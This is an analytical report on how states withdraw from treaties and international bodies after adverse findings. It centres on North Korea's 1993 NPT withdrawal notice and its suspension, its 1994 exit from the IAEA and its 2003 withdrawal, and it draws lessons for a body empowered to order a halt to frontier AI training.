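# Leaving international bodies after adverse findings, and what this means for an AI halt

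## How states leave treaties and international bodies

States join treaties and international organisations by consent, and most of the time they can leave again. Voluntary withdrawal, or exit, is an ordinary legal act, but it creates a particular difficulty for any body that judges its own members. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, relies on governments to admit its inspectors, keep the accounts they check, and fund its work. A government that the Agency finds at fault can respond by leaving, and the Agency may then lose the access, information and money that government provided. An international body with the power to order an AI halt, meaning a stop to frontier AI training (the training of the most capable AI systems) above some limit, would depend on governments in much the same way. How far the threat of exit would constrain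 such a body can be judged partly from the law and partly from what states did when other bodies ruled against them or disappointed them.

### The bodies and their powers

The IAEA, established by a 1957 Statute, promotes the peaceful use of atomic energy and runs safeguards, which are inspections and accounting checks meant to detect anyone turning civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its widest inspection duties come from a separate agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Every other party gives up nuclear weapons and must, under Article III, accept IAEA safeguards on the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026)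 counts 191 parties. It includes North Korea because the legal dispute over that country's 2003 exit has never ended.

Each state without nuclear weapons concludes a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), following the model in the Agency's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and the Agency checks them against its own measurements. The government may turn down particular inspectors, though repeated refusals go to the Agency's Board of Governors. These obligations do not depend on membership of the Agency. Under the model, NPT parties that do not belong to the IAEA must pay the full cost of their own inspections, so a state that quits the Agency but stays in the NPT must still give it access. To quit the Agency, a member need only write to the United States government,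 the Statute's depositary, and does not have to give reasons. It still owes its share of that year's budget.

The Board, made up of 35 member states, makes adverse findings, which are formal conclusions that a named state has broken an obligation or that the body cannot verify whether the state has kept it. Under the model agreement, the Board can act without proving that a state diverted anything, as long as it finds that the Agency cannot verify that no diversion took place. A state can take most disputes about its agreement to arbitration, but not a dispute about that finding. Inspectors report any non-compliance they find to the director general, who passes the report to the Board, which reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes this chain as automatic in theory,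 because the word "shall" applies to every step. But a majority of the governments voting on the Board must agree that non-compliance occurred, and VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases in the Agency's history.

The Board's referral to the Security Council matters because the Agency has few penalties of its own. It can cut off assistance, ask for equipment back and, by a two-thirds vote of its members, suspend a state's rights of membership, but suspension is a weak threat to a government already thinking of leaving. The Security Council, five of whose fifteen members have a veto, decides whether a situation threatens international peace, and can impose sanctions or authorise force under the UN Charter.

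The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, collects reports of disease outbreaks from its members and advises them. Its director-general can also declare an international health emergency, but such a declaration is about a danger, not a state's wrongdoing. The WHO had made no adverse finding against the United States when the United States decided to leave. An AI halt could be based on an adverse finding, as an order to one state whose developers had crossed a limit, or it could resemble an emergency declaration, announcing to all states that training above the limit had become too dangerous.

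### The general law of exit

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for leaving a treaty. These rules also apply to international organisations, because an organisation's constitution is itself a treaty. Under Article 54, a state may leave in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties agree. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012) found that most exit clauses require advance notice, usually of six or twelve months, and that few require a state to give reasons. The typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs. According to Helfer, a state that leaves without meeting the treaty's conditions remains a party and may be in breach.

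Some treaties have no exit clause. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars states from leaving these unless the parties meant to allow exit or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state relying on either ground must give twelve months' notice. Gerald Fitzmaurice, reporting to the UN's International Law Commission in 1957, presumed that no party could leave such a treaty on its own, with some exceptions. In a later report, Humphrey Waldock proposed listing the types of treaty that states could leave, such as the constitution of an international organisation, and those they could not, such as a disarmament treaty. The drafters disagreed over the lists and compromised on a test of intent and "nature", both of which are often hard to establish.

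In practice, states have tried to leave even when a treaty has no exit clause. The WHO's constitution has none, but in the early Cold War the Soviet Union and eight Eastern European states announced that they were leaving. They later came back, accepted the description of their absence as a pause in participation, and paid part of the dues for the years away. North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty that also lacks an exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could leave. It reasoned that the drafters had deliberately omitted an exit clause, since they had included one in comparable treaties, and that the rights belonged to the people living in the country, whatever its government did. The UN Secretary-General held that North Korea would need the consent of every other party. By 2000, North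 Korea was filing reports under the covenant again.

A state that lawfully leaves a treaty remains responsible for breaches it committed before exit. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawal ends a state's duties under the treaty only from the day it takes effect, so the state must comply in full during the notice period between its formal notice and that day. Under Article 43, the state also remains bound by any treaty duty that also exists under general international law. After Trinidad and Tobago left the American Convention on Human Rights in the late 1990s, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights kept its jurisdiction over complaints about what the government had done before the exit took effect.

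Helfer argues that these rules discourage states from leaving to escape blame for past conduct. This is plausible where the evidence is already on file or victims can bring it to a commission themselves, but less so where a body must enter the country to find out what happened.

### Article X.1 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT has an exit clause, Article X.1. Its drafters took most of it from the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004) describes the negotiations. The Soviet Union thought a clause unnecessary, since a sovereign state could always leave. The Americans insisted on one, saying that the Senate would not ratify the treaty without it. The clause also made the treaty more acceptable to West Germany and Italy, which were reluctant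 to renounce nuclear weapons permanently when NATO might not last.

Each party to the NPT has the right to withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, so the leaving state is the judge of its own case. This type of provision is called an extraordinary-events clause. The events must relate to the subject matter of the treaty, so a dispute over fishing rights would not qualify, but the negotiators deliberately left the boundaries vague. The state must give all the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice, including a statement of the events. The test ban treaty requires neither notice to the Council nor a statement. Brazil objected to involving the Council because some of its members might not belong to the NPT. Romania tried to remove the statement requirement, arguing that the content was a matter only for the government concerned.

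The statement constrains a government somewhat, because the government must have grounds for leaving and put them in writing, where other governments can challenge them. Some legal writers cited by Nielsen and Simpson add that it must judge in good faith. But it doesn't need anyone's approval to leave. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Security Council may review and judge the grounds but cannot veto the exit. To do more, the Council would have to use its general powers over threats to peace.

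A state can invoke the withdrawal clause in Article X.1 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty even if it has breached the treaty. The general law is stricter. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a state that pleads a fundamental change of circumstances cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach, but Article X.1 has no such proviso. During the negotiations, Egypt argued unsuccessfully that exit should not be a matter of absolute discretion but should depend on what other states did, such as another party violating the treaty or an outsider supplying nuclear weapons. American officials also emphasized violations by others when they explained what might count as an extraordinary event. Nielsen and Simpson found little sign that anyone had considered a state leaving without such provocation, and a state that leaves because inspectors caught it in a violation seems to be such a case.

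A safeguards agreement based on the IAEA's model remains in force only while the state is party to the NPT. Inspectors lose their right of entry under that agreement when the state's withdrawal takes effect, so the Board and the Security Council have only the three-month notice period in which to use it. Inspectors may still have some access afterward if the state has older safeguards agreements. The model allows a state to suspend these only while the NPT agreement is in force, so they could revive when it ends, but they may not cover everything the inspectors want to see.

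The Security Council tried to narrow the gap in resolution 1887, printed in full in the United Nations' *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts* (2009). The Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged exporters to reserve a right to demand nuclear material and equipment back from a state that withdraws, and urged them to require that safeguards continue on anything they supplied before a safeguards agreement ended. These are requests to exporting countries, and the resolution creates no power to refuse a withdrawal. More recently, the Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a working paper submitted by eleven states, lists "discouraging withdrawal" among its topics. But the three preparatory meetings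 for the treaty's 2026 review, held from 2023 to 2025, produced no substantive agreement on any topic, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

### Threat, notice, exit and non-cooperation

A government may threaten to leave, give notice, leave, or stay and refuse to cooperate, and these are easily confused. In the broad sense, an exit threat is any statement, bill or formal notice that a state will leave, made before the exit takes effect. Of these, only formal notice has consequences under the treaty.

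In September 2026, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill on leaving the NPT to parliament's presiding board, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). On 23 November, a lawmaker said that several such bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the authorities, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). Neither step started the treaty's three-month notice period, so Iran's duties under the treaty did not change.

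Withdrawal takes effect some time after a state gives notice, and Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets the state revoke the notice at any time before then. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer, 2019) records that South Africa and the Gambia both revoked their notices of withdrawal from the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences, while Burundi went through with its withdrawal. A government can therefore use a notice to bargain without committing itself to leave.

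A withdrawal takes effect when the notice period ends, whether or not anyone has accepted the state's reasons. Under Helfer's general rule, a state that skipped a required step has not left. For the NPT, however, Nielsen and Simpson consider the consequences of a defective withdrawal uncertain and presumably a matter for the Security Council.

A state can refuse to cooperate without leaving. It remains bound by the obligations it breaks, and the body can still make findings against it. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* recounts. The draft resolution, quoted in PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog censures Iran*, cited many failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that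 month and attacked the country again on 28 February 2026. The Agency has done almost no safeguards work there since the February attacks, so Iran's refusal to cooperate cannot explain all of the lost access. The Board nevertheless referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in twenty years, as Gauquelin and Zappei (2026) reported in *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*. Iran was then still a party to the NPT, and its safeguards agreement was still in force.

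## North Korea's notice of withdrawal, 1993 to 1994

On 12 March 1993 North Korea became the first state to give notice that it would leave the NPT. It was responding to a demand that it let IAEA inspectors into two places it had not declared. The IAEA's Board did not find it in non-compliance until 1 April, almost three weeks later, although the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) recounts the finding first and mentions the notice afterwards, as a parallel event. The dates, and the letters the two sides exchanged, are in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (INFCIRC/419, 1993).

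### The samples and the suspected waste sites

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992. The next month, North Korea gave the Agency an initial report on its nuclear material, and inspectors began to check it. Two facilities at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre, mattered most. One was a small reactor, rated at 5 megawatts of electricity, which had run since 1986. The other was a nearly finished plant that North Korea called the Radiochemical Laboratory. It was designed for reprocessing, which means dissolving used reactor fuel to separate out the plutonium, a material that can be used in bombs.

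North Korea declared that it had reprocessed fuel there only once, in 1990, using damaged rods from the reactor. It let inspectors sample the plutonium and the leftover waste solutions. The mix of plutonium isotopes in fuel changes with time in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from a single batch should match each other and fit the reactor's operating history. From July 1992, the inspectors found that the samples did not match as expected.

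Hans Blix, the Agency's director general, explained the mismatch to the Security Council in a briefing that the IAEA (1993) published. The isotopic composition of the waste pointed to plutonium that North Korea had not declared, and the declared plutonium pointed to waste that inspectors had not seen. Blix compared the two to gloves that don't match, which meant there should be two more somewhere. The Agency's analyses suggested several rounds of reprocessing, but North Korea had declared only one.

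The Agency could not tell from the samples how much plutonium was undeclared, because a drop of solution has the same composition whether it comes from a flask or a tank. It could say only that the amount might be "grams or kilograms". Several kilograms could make a bomb, while a few grams would be left over from laboratory work.

The waste mattered because it was harder to hide than the plutonium, and samples of it could help to show what had gone through the plant. Blix told the Council that a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more room than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. A government needs a purpose-built store for that waste.

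The Agency suspected two sites at Yongbyon. One was a building near the Radiochemical Laboratory, which its officials had visited briefly in September 1992. Their hosts told them it had one storey, and they saw some military equipment inside. Satellite pictures taken during construction showed a lower storey, since hidden by landscaping. The second had the layout of a waste store, much like one the Agency knew from Tuwaitha, outside Baghdad. Pictures from autumn 1992 showed it being covered with earth. The road to it had been erased, and trees and shrubs had been planted. The Agency said the pictures came from a third party, which North Korea identified as the United States and accused of fabricating the intelligence.

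### From the demand for access to the referral

Blix first tried to get samples without using the Agency's strongest legal power. In late 1992 he asked for an informal visit, under an earlier North Korean invitation to see any site, declared or not. He thought the government would find this easier to accept. The minister of atomic energy, Choi Hak Gun, did not refuse at the meeting, but no permission followed. A mission to Pyongyang in January 1993 and nearly two weeks of talks with an inspection team also failed.

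On 9 February Blix formally requested a special inspection, which goes beyond routine inspections and may include places the state has not declared. The Agency had never used this power at an undeclared site. Choi came to Vienna with some new data about the reactor but offered no access. The Board then met in closed session and looked at the satellite pictures. On 25 February it decided, without a vote, that access to the two sites was "essential and urgent". Under the safeguards agreement, once the Board decides that an action is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to act without delay, even if the state has taken the dispute to arbitration. The Board told Blix to report back within a month.

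Blix proposed that a team arrive on 16 March. On 10 March Choi replied that North Korea could not consider receiving it, because the United States and South Korea had resumed a large joint military exercise called Team Spirit and North Korea had declared a "state of semi-war". Blix answered the same day that neither could interrupt the safeguards agreement. Two days later North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

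On 16 March Choi wrote that North Korea could not receive inspection teams. The Board asked again for access on 18 March, and Blix then warned that without it he would have to report non-compliance. On 30 March Choi offered to consult about the safeguards agreement but refused to discuss special inspections. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the Agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone into weapons, and it reported both findings to the Security Council.

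North Korea therefore gave notice before the referral, but it clearly expected one. In its statement of 12 March, it predicted that the United States would take any refusal to the Security Council and seek collective sanctions. Giving notice did not prevent this and may have weakened North Korea's legal position. In his report to the Board, Blix listed the refusal of ordinary inspections as a separate breach from the refusal of access to the two suspected sites. A body with the power to declare an AI halt might likewise face a notice of withdrawal as soon as its inspectors asked to see something, well before it had made any ruling.

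### North Korea's reasons and the Agency's replies

The government's statement, which the IAEA printed with its report, gave two main grounds. One was the military threat. North Korea called the Team Spirit exercise a rehearsal for nuclear war. The United States and South Korea had suspended the exercise before inspections began in 1992 and resumed it while inspections were under way. North Korea also said that the United States still kept nuclear weapons in South Korea, despite having announced their removal, and that it had joined the treaty to remove the American nuclear threat.

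North Korea's other ground for withdrawing was the Agency's conduct. It accused some IAEA officials of acting for the United States, its enemy in a war that had never formally ended. It said that the two sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work, and that if it opened one military site, the Americans would ask for another. It also complained that inspectors ignored its demand to examine American bases in the South, and that the Agency tolerated nuclear ambitions in Japan and South Korea.

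Blix replied that the suspicion had started with the Agency's own samples and with information North Korea had supplied. He said that having found a mismatch, the Agency could not ignore pictures of places that looked like waste stores. He added that a state could not put a site beyond inspection by calling it military or placing military equipment there. He offered to arrange the visit in a way that protected legitimate secrets, provided inspectors could still take samples.

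North Korea had some reason to worry about espionage, since a hostile power had apparently chosen where the inspectors should look. But that worry was about how inspectors should conduct a visit, which Blix had offered to negotiate, and it does not explain why the plutonium and the waste did not match. The complaint was also circular as grounds for withdrawal, because one of the extraordinary events it cited was the Agency's attempt to check whether North Korea was complying with the treaty.

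The statement also left room for bargaining, because it set conditions for staying. North Korea said that its position would not change until the United States stopped its nuclear threats and the Agency's staff returned to impartiality. It wanted most of the concessions to come from Washington.

### What would have lapsed on 12 June

On the day of the announcement, Blix wrote to Choi that the safeguards agreement remained in force. Under its Article 26, inspectors kept all their rights until the notice period ended on 12 June.

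North Korea did not openly dispute this for long. In April its officials said they would carry out the agreement during the three-month notice period and had never rejected ordinary inspections, according to a report by Blix in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993). Yet the only team to visit in that period, which came from 10 to 14 May, serviced cameras and other surveillance equipment at the reactor and the Radiochemical Laboratory. It did no ordinary inspection work and did not see the suspected waste sites.

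If the withdrawal had taken effect on 12 June, inspectors would have had only a 1977 safeguards agreement to rely on, which covered a research reactor and a small experimental assembly. It did not cover the 5-megawatt reactor, the Radiochemical Laboratory or the suspected waste sites, so the government could have lawfully shut inspectors out of every site that mattered to the dispute.

On 11 May, a month before the deadline, the Security Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement, as the Board had specified in February. The Council also asked Blix to keep consulting and urged other governments to encourage North Korea to respond positively, but it imposed no penalty. Thirteen members voted in favour and none against, while China and Pakistan abstained, according to a United Nations account. North Korea called the resolution interference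 in its internal affairs and an obstacle to talks with the Agency, though by then it was preparing to talk to the United States instead.

### The suspended notice

American and North Korean officials met in New York from 2 June, led by Robert Gallucci, an assistant secretary of state, and Kang Sok Ju, a first vice minister of foreign affairs. Quinones (2008), the American note-taker, described the last two days in *VOA Note #13*. Kang stalled, hoping the Americans would offer more as the deadline approached. Officials in Washington feared that if North Korea left, other states would follow and the non-proliferation system would begin to break down. Gallucci still held to his position, and by the evening of 10 June Kang had gained nothing beyond what Gallucci had offered that morning.

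The Americans still wanted two things: for North Korea to stay in the NPT and to maintain "full scope safeguards", meaning inspections of all its nuclear material. On 11 June one of Kang's colleagues, Li Yong-ho, proposed that North Korea "suspend" its withdrawal. Gallucci accepted in return for a promise about safeguards.

The published text was weaker than that promise. The *Joint Statement of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the United States* (1993) listed principles both governments agreed on, including assurances against the threat and use of force and the "impartial application" of full-scope safeguards. The word "impartial" echoed North Korea's complaint against the Agency. North Korea then announced that it had decided "unilaterally to suspend" its withdrawal, which had not yet taken effect, for "as long as it considers necessary". It did not revoke the notice, promise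 to admit inspectors by any date or mention the two waste sites.

Quinones recalled that Gallucci also made a private concession. After the press conference, Kang took Gallucci aside and said that North Korea's military would never accept special inspections and would use any mention of them to block further progress. Gallucci agreed to keep the term out of future statements and agreements, although the Board had called special inspections essential and urgent. Quinones's account is imperfect. He wrote it fifteen years later and said that special inspections needed the Security Council's authorisation, which the safeguards agreement did not require. But he was one of the four people in the conversation, and the term does disappear from the bargaining that followed.

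President Clinton (1993), in *Statement on Nuclear Nonproliferation Talks With North Korea*, called North Korea's suspension of its withdrawal "a first but vital step". Fisher (1993), in *Clinton Must Press Ahead to End North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, found little reassurance in it. The suspension kept North Korea in the treaty with one day of its notice period left, and ten years later its government claimed that it needed only that day to leave.

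### A claim to special status

The two sides soon disagreed about what a suspended withdrawal meant. On 16 June Blix told Choi that since North Korea had not left the NPT, its safeguards agreement still applied. North Korea replied in effect that it was neither fully in the treaty nor fully out of it. It would let the Agency preserve the "continuity of safeguards", mainly by servicing cameras and checking seals, but it would discuss full inspections only with the United States.

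In *Letter Dated 21 April 1994 from the Permanent Representative*, Ambassador Pak (1994) sent the Security Council a foreign ministry memorandum setting out North Korea's legal case. The ministry argued that the safeguards agreement had been "as good as suspended" since 12 June 1993, the day the withdrawal would have taken effect. It said North Korea's parliament had approved the agreement only on the premise that no nuclear power would threaten the country. It also claimed that the Agency had broken the agreement by inventing the mismatch, and that this entitled North Korea to suspend it under the Vienna Convention's rule on material breach.

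The first argument fails because, if the withdrawal had not taken effect, North Korea was still party to the NPT, and Article 26 kept the safeguards agreement in force. The argument about breach depends on the claim that the Agency was lying about its samples, and the memorandum contains no technical evidence that it was.

The ministry had a stronger argument when it pointed to what others had done. By its account, Thomas Hubbard, an American official, said in December 1993 that Washington understood North Korea's "unique status" and wanted it to accept the technical requirements for continuity, "not the Agency's legal requirements". This is North Korea's version of a private conversation, but the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994) confirms that in February 1994 the Agency settled a list of inspection activities with North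 Korea without agreeing on their formal basis. The Agency never accepted that North Korea had a special legal status, but it had to negotiate each visit as if North Korea had something like one.

In August 1993 North Korea allowed inspectors to carry out only part of their planned work. When an Agency team came to Pyongyang for talks in September, North Korean officials refused to discuss the waste sites or the missing plutonium. They demanded that the Agency apologise, rescind its resolutions on special inspections and non-compliance, and hold the responsible staff to account. No inspectors worked in the country for several months after that. In December Blix told the Board that safeguards there no longer gave any meaningful assurance that even the declared facilities were peaceful. The Agency had now lost much of its knowledge of those facilities, although the dispute had begun over two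 undeclared sites.

Inspectors returned on 3 March 1994, after further American talks with North Korea, to work through the February list at seven facilities. At the Radiochemical Laboratory, North Korea stopped them from taking certain radiation measurements and from wiping surfaces for samples around the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. Such samples bore on the old mismatch, and the ministry openly wrote in its memorandum that North Korea feared the Agency would use them to allege new inconsistencies. The Board found North Korea in further non-compliance on 21 March, and ten days later the president of the Security Council called on it to let the inspectors finish. North Korea later allowed some of the blocked work as "a special exception", citing progress in its talks with Washington.

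The gap in inspections did not by itself mean that North Korea had made more plutonium. Surveillance at the laboratory had failed at times since February 1993, and inspectors found broken seals. But they also took samples and measurements in March and May 1994, and the results available by September showed no sign that the laboratory had reprocessed recently used fuel.

### The reactor core and the exit from the IAEA

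The other main evidence about the past was in the reactor. North Korea said that the reactor still contained its first load of fuel, except for a few damaged rods that it had declared removing. If it had secretly replaced fuel earlier, the old rods could have supplied undeclared plutonium. When operators emptied the reactor, inspectors could test North Korea's claim by setting aside selected rods and later measuring how long they had been in use. This would no longer be possible once the rods were mixed together.

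The Agency had explained these requirements in February 1993. On 19 April 1994 North Korea announced that it would soon refuel the reactor, and on 12 May it said it had already begun. The Agency called this a serious violation and sent officials to negotiate. They found that the work was moving so fast that the opportunity to preserve the evidence would be lost within days. On 30 May the president of the Security Council urged North Korea to proceed only in a way that preserved it. The Agency offered three methods for doing so and said no technical or safety reason ruled out any of them.

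North Korea said it had proposed its own method for keeping later measurement possible. In a letter that the United Nations (1994) circulated, it complained that the Agency had gone to the Security Council before giving it a technical answer. The Agency believed the North Korean method could not reveal whether operators had removed fuel in past years. The unloading continued, and in early June Blix reported that the loss was irreversible. North Korea did this damage while it was a party to the NPT and its safeguards agreement was in force.

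On 10 June the IAEA Board found that North Korea was widening its non-compliance and suspended all technical assistance to it except medical projects. North Korea immediately said that it would no longer guarantee the continuity of safeguards and would ask the only two inspectors in the country to leave (Whitaker 1994, *UN nuclear agency takes first crack at N Korea*). Three days later it left the IAEA, which it had joined in 1974.

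North Korea left the IAEA by a letter that its foreign minister, Kim Yong Nam, sent to the United States, the depositary, on 13 June 1994. The withdrawal took effect the same day. The IAEA's *The Withdrawal of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1994) prints the note, in which Kim used the language of the NPT to say that the Board's sanctions had jeopardised the country's supreme interests. This time North Korea was responding to a penalty the Board had just imposed, whereas in March 1993 it had given notice of leaving the treaty before any finding.

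Leaving the IAEA changed little about inspections legally, and the Agency held that the safeguards agreement remained fully valid. North Korea gave up its seat and any assistance it might have regained. In July it told inspectors that, having left the Agency, it no longer recognised the February list. For a time it denied them access to the fuel fabrication plant and the fresh fuel store.

North Korea kept letting IAEA inspectors in after it left the agency, but how much access they had depended on how well its talks with Washington went. After former US President Jimmy Carter met North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, in June, the government dropped its objection to a continuous inspection presence at Yongbyon. By 12 September inspectors were back at the two facilities they had asked to enter in July. North Korean officials said that progress with the Americans had made this possible, and that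 access to a new production line at the Radiochemical Laboratory would depend on the next meetings.

### The Agreed Framework

The United States was seeking sanctions before Carter's visit. At a press conference after the visit, printed in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1994), Clinton denied having made concessions. He said Washington would suspend its push for sanctions only while talks continued and North Korea verifiably froze its nuclear programme, which meant neither refuelling the reactor nor reprocessing spent fuel.

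On 21 October 1994, the two governments expanded this into a longer agreement, the Agreed Framework. North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors at Yongbyon and related facilities, including two larger reactors still under construction. According to NTI, a nuclear security organisation, North Korea also agreed to store the fuel already removed from the small reactor and dispose of it without reprocessing it in North Korea. In return, the United States would arrange for supplies of heavy fuel oil and for light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts. Light-water reactors are less convenient for making bomb material. The Security Council asked the Agency to monitor the freeze.

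The Agreed Framework postponed the dispute over past plutonium. North Korea had to comply fully with its safeguards agreement before it received the key nuclear parts of the new reactors. Until then, inspectors could watch the frozen facilities but had no agreed date for examining the suspected waste sites. Quinones recalls that Gallucci got Kang to accept a phrase about satisfying the IAEA's needs, in the hope that this would make a special inspection unnecessary.

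On one reading, North Korea had shown that threatening to leave wins concessions. After giving notice, it got direct talks with the United States, security assurances, and eventually a promise of reactors and oil. The special inspection it had refused never took place. Some of these gains were smaller than they appeared. Quinones notes that the United States gave all NPT members the same promise not to strike first with nuclear weapons. The reactors were valuable, but contractors did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. The delay over the waste sites was worth more to North Korea, which gave up little to get it, because it protected whatever the government had hidden.

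On the other reading, the United States gained more from the deal. For eight years North Korea did not run the small reactor or the Radiochemical Laboratory, and inspectors were continuously present at Yongbyon. The freeze was stricter than the NPT, which allows a state to reprocess fuel under inspection. If North Korea had let its withdrawal take effect in June 1993, the Agency would have had no right under the NPT agreement to be there.

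Both readings overstate how much the notice of March 1993 contributed to the outcome. North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, which led to a year of partial inspections, during which it emptied the reactor and destroyed evidence. The freeze came only after that, when North Korea had a full load of used fuel it could reprocess and the United States was pressing for sanctions. The notice itself moved the argument from the Agency, which wanted an answer about the past, to Washington, which cared more about stopping future production. That helped North Korea considerably, and the Americans had their own reasons to accept it.

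The dispute had begun over North Korea's initial report of 1992, which remained unverified. According to the IAEA, it held 17 rounds of technical talks with North Korea after 1994 without settling the key issues. In September 2000 the IAEA estimated that verifying the report would take three to four years, but North Korea would not discuss a programme for doing so. Verification had to be settled before the first key reactor parts were delivered, which the builders expected to happen in mid-2005, but North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002.

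## North Korea's exit in 2003 and the dispute over its validity

The Agreed Framework of 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and new reactors, collapsed in a dispute over uranium enrichment. In early October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States had evidence of a secret programme to enrich uranium, which would give North Korea a second way to make bomb material. The United States announced on 16 October that the North Koreans had admitted to having the programme. Details of the admission remained sketchy, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *North Korea Turns Its Back on NPT in Spiralling Diplomatic Confrontation* (2003), a chronology of the crisis. North Korea later denied having such a programme, as the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* recounts.

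### The end of the freeze

The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization, an American-led consortium, supplied the oil, 500,000 tons a year. Its board suspended deliveries on 14 November, and the last cargo, already dispatched, arrived five days later. North Korea's foreign ministry called the suspension a "wanton violation" of the Agreed Framework and argued that Washington had broken the agreement first, by listing North Korea as part of an "axis of evil" and as a target for pre-emptive nuclear attack. Jimmy Carter, whose visit to Pyongyang had opened the way to the agreement, pointed out that the Americans had stopped the oil and had not yet built the reactors.

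The IAEA sent North Korea two faxes in mid-November asking about enrichment and offering talks. North Korea did not reply, and on 29 November the IAEA's Board insisted that it do so. The foreign minister, Paek Nam Sun, answered that the United States was manipulating the Board. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would lift the freeze and resume running and building reactors. It blamed the loss of the oil, not the Board's resolution.

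Restarting the reactor would have ended the freeze without breaching the NPT, which lets a state run reactors as long as inspectors can check them. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Hans Blix as the Agency's director general, therefore proposed an urgent meeting of technical experts to work out how to move from monitoring the freeze to normal inspections. North Korea instead asked the Agency to remove its seals and cameras, and warned that it would otherwise act alone.

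From 21 December, North Korean workers cut seals and disabled cameras at the reactor. They then did the same at the pool that held about 8,000 used fuel rods, and later at the fuel plant and the Radiochemical Laboratory, where they could separate plutonium from the rods. On 27 December the government ordered the inspectors to leave, and the Agency agreed to withdraw them on 31 December.

The Board met on 6 January 2003 and unanimously deplored North Korea's actions "in the strongest terms". Its resolution was an adverse finding in one respect, because it stated that the Agency could no longer verify that North Korea had not diverted nuclear material. But the Board only warned that North Korea would be in further non-compliance, on top of the breaches found in 1993 and 1994, unless it took all the required safeguards measures. On 8 January, ElBaradei said he would wait "weeks and not months"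 before asking the Board to refer the matter to the Security Council.

The two sides also disagreed about who should move first. North Korea's ambassador in Beijing said a non-aggression treaty with the United States would easily settle the nuclear issue. A State Department spokesman replied that Washington would not "pay for this horse again". The Agency's spokeswoman said North Korea would get talks, and some of what it was asking for, once it had shown concretely that it was willing to comply (RFE/RL, 2003).

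### The statement of 10 January and the day count

On 10 January, four days after the Board's resolution, North Korea declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal from the NPT and said it was also free from its safeguards agreement. It said that the United States was trying to stifle it and was using the IAEA as a tool. It also said that the United States had abandoned the promises in their joint statement of June 1993, and that the suspension of its withdrawal therefore no longer held. It said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons and might prove this to the United States through a separate arrangement between the two countries, which would have excluded the IAEA.

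The government's arithmetic was correct. It had given notice on 12 March 1993, so the three-month notice period would end on 12 June. It suspended the withdrawal on 11 June, after 91 of the 92 days. If the count stopped then and resumed on 10 January 2003, one day was left. Paek therefore wrote to the president of the Security Council that the withdrawal would take effect from 11 January. The legal dispute is about whether a state can stop and restart the count.

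Neither the NPT nor the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties provides for suspending a notice of withdrawal. The convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but the state must then start the process again if it later decides to withdraw. On this view, North Korea's "suspension" was actually a revocation. The Agreed Framework supports that reading because North Korea promised in it to remain a party to the NPT, which is hard to reconcile with keeping a notice of withdrawal pending.

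North Korea can reply that in 1993 it deliberately suspended its withdrawal only for as long as it considered necessary. The joint statement it issued with the United States included that condition. North Korea afterwards claimed a special status between membership and withdrawal, which suggests it had not changed its mind about leaving the treaty.

But the United States could not waive the notice period for the other parties, and this is the weakest point in North Korea's case. Article X.1 entitles every other party and the Security Council to three months' notice. If North Korea's method were lawful, any government could give notice, suspend it with one day left, and then keep the right to leave overnight for as long as it liked. The notice period is meant to give the other parties time to respond, and they would have none when the exit came.

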